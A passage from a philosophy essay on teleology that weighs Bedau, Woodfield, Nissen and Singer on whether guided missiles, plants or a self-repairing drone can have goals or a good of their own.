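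Someone who holds that only living things have purposes could respond that the drone would be alive. That may be a reasonable use of "alive", but the claim is then about how a thing is organised, and no longer about whether it grew or was built. Jonas might still ask whether the drone felt any concern about running out of metal. That question is harder, and we could not answer it by watching the drone replace its fins.

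### Can anything be good or bad for a missile?

Bedau also ties goals to benefit, but in his view the thing that has the goal doesn't have to be the one that benefits. He counts both a woodpecker looking for grubs and a guided missile as goal-directed. The woodpecker's search benefits the woodpecker, while the missile's pursuit can benefit its users, just as an engine governor benefits its users. So someone who ties goals to value can still treat being goal-directed and having a good of one's own as different properties.

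Bedau gives three conditions for X to be good for Y. Y must have interests of its own, Y's good must not depend on how anyone else values it, and X must promote those interests or be part of them. Water is good for a plant because it makes the plant better off, whether or not the plant cares about it. By this standard, keeping a missile dry is good for the air force. It would be good for the missile only if the missile could be better or worse off regardless of what the air force wanted.

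He admits that it would take a theory of value to explain why plants qualify while sticks, stones and solar systems don't. He relies on most people seeming to agree that plants do. He also tries to make the idea less mysterious by separating this kind of goodness from moral values such as justice. Botanists can find out whether a plant is flourishing in the same way they find out other facts about it. On the organisational account, a plant's interests lie in whatever keeps its parts maintaining one another, which could supply some of the missing theory.

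The word "good" can hide the difference between artefacts and organisms. Andrew Woodfield, one of Nagel's critics, had tried to analyse all statements about purpose in terms of something good. Nissen (1983), in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, objects that the word changes its meaning. When Woodfield discusses the functions of artefacts, "good" means that somebody desires the result. When he discusses biological functions, it means that the result is beneficial. A desired result may not be beneficial, because people sometimes want things that harm them. If a pilot shoots down an airliner by mistake, the missile has given the pilot the hit he or she wanted, but it has benefited nobody.

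Peter Singer rejects the sort of reasoning that says having a goal is enough to give a thing interests. On this reasoning, whatever helps a thing reach its goal is good for it, so a clear sky is good for a heat-seeking missile and a flare is bad for it. In *The Environment*, a chapter of his book *Practical Ethics*, Singer responds to Albert Schweitzer, who wrote of a will to live in all living things, and the philosopher Paul Taylor, who held that every living thing pursues its own good. Singer replies that plants are not conscious, so they pursue things only in a metaphorical sense. He argues that one might as well say that a river strives to reach the sea, or that a guided missile's "good" is to "blow itself up along with its target".

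Singer also says that plants, rivers and missiles can all be explained in purely physical terms. This adds little to his argument, because a complete physical explanation of a falcon's flight would not show that the falcon wasn't hungry. His argument depends mainly on consciousness. We can ask what it is like for a possum to drown, even if we can't answer very precisely, but there is nothing it is like for a tree to have its roots under water. But Singer, unlike Bedau, is chiefly concerned with which interests count morally. Water could be good for a pine even if nobody owed it to the pine to supply it. They disagree about whether plants literally have a good of their own, but neither gives any reason to think that missiles do.

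It is also hard to say what a missile's good would be if it had one. Suppose a museum removes a missile's explosive, cuts the wire to its fins and keeps it in a dry glass case for a century. That is about the worst outcome for the missile if its good is to reach its target, but almost the best if its good is to stay intact. For a falcon, catching prey and staying alive mostly go together, and where they conflict there are facts about its health and suffering to consider. There seem to be no such facts about the missile, which is a reason to think that neither reaching its target nor staying intact is good or bad for it. The scrap-hunting drone is different, because the glass case would cut it off from the metal it needs to replace its parts.
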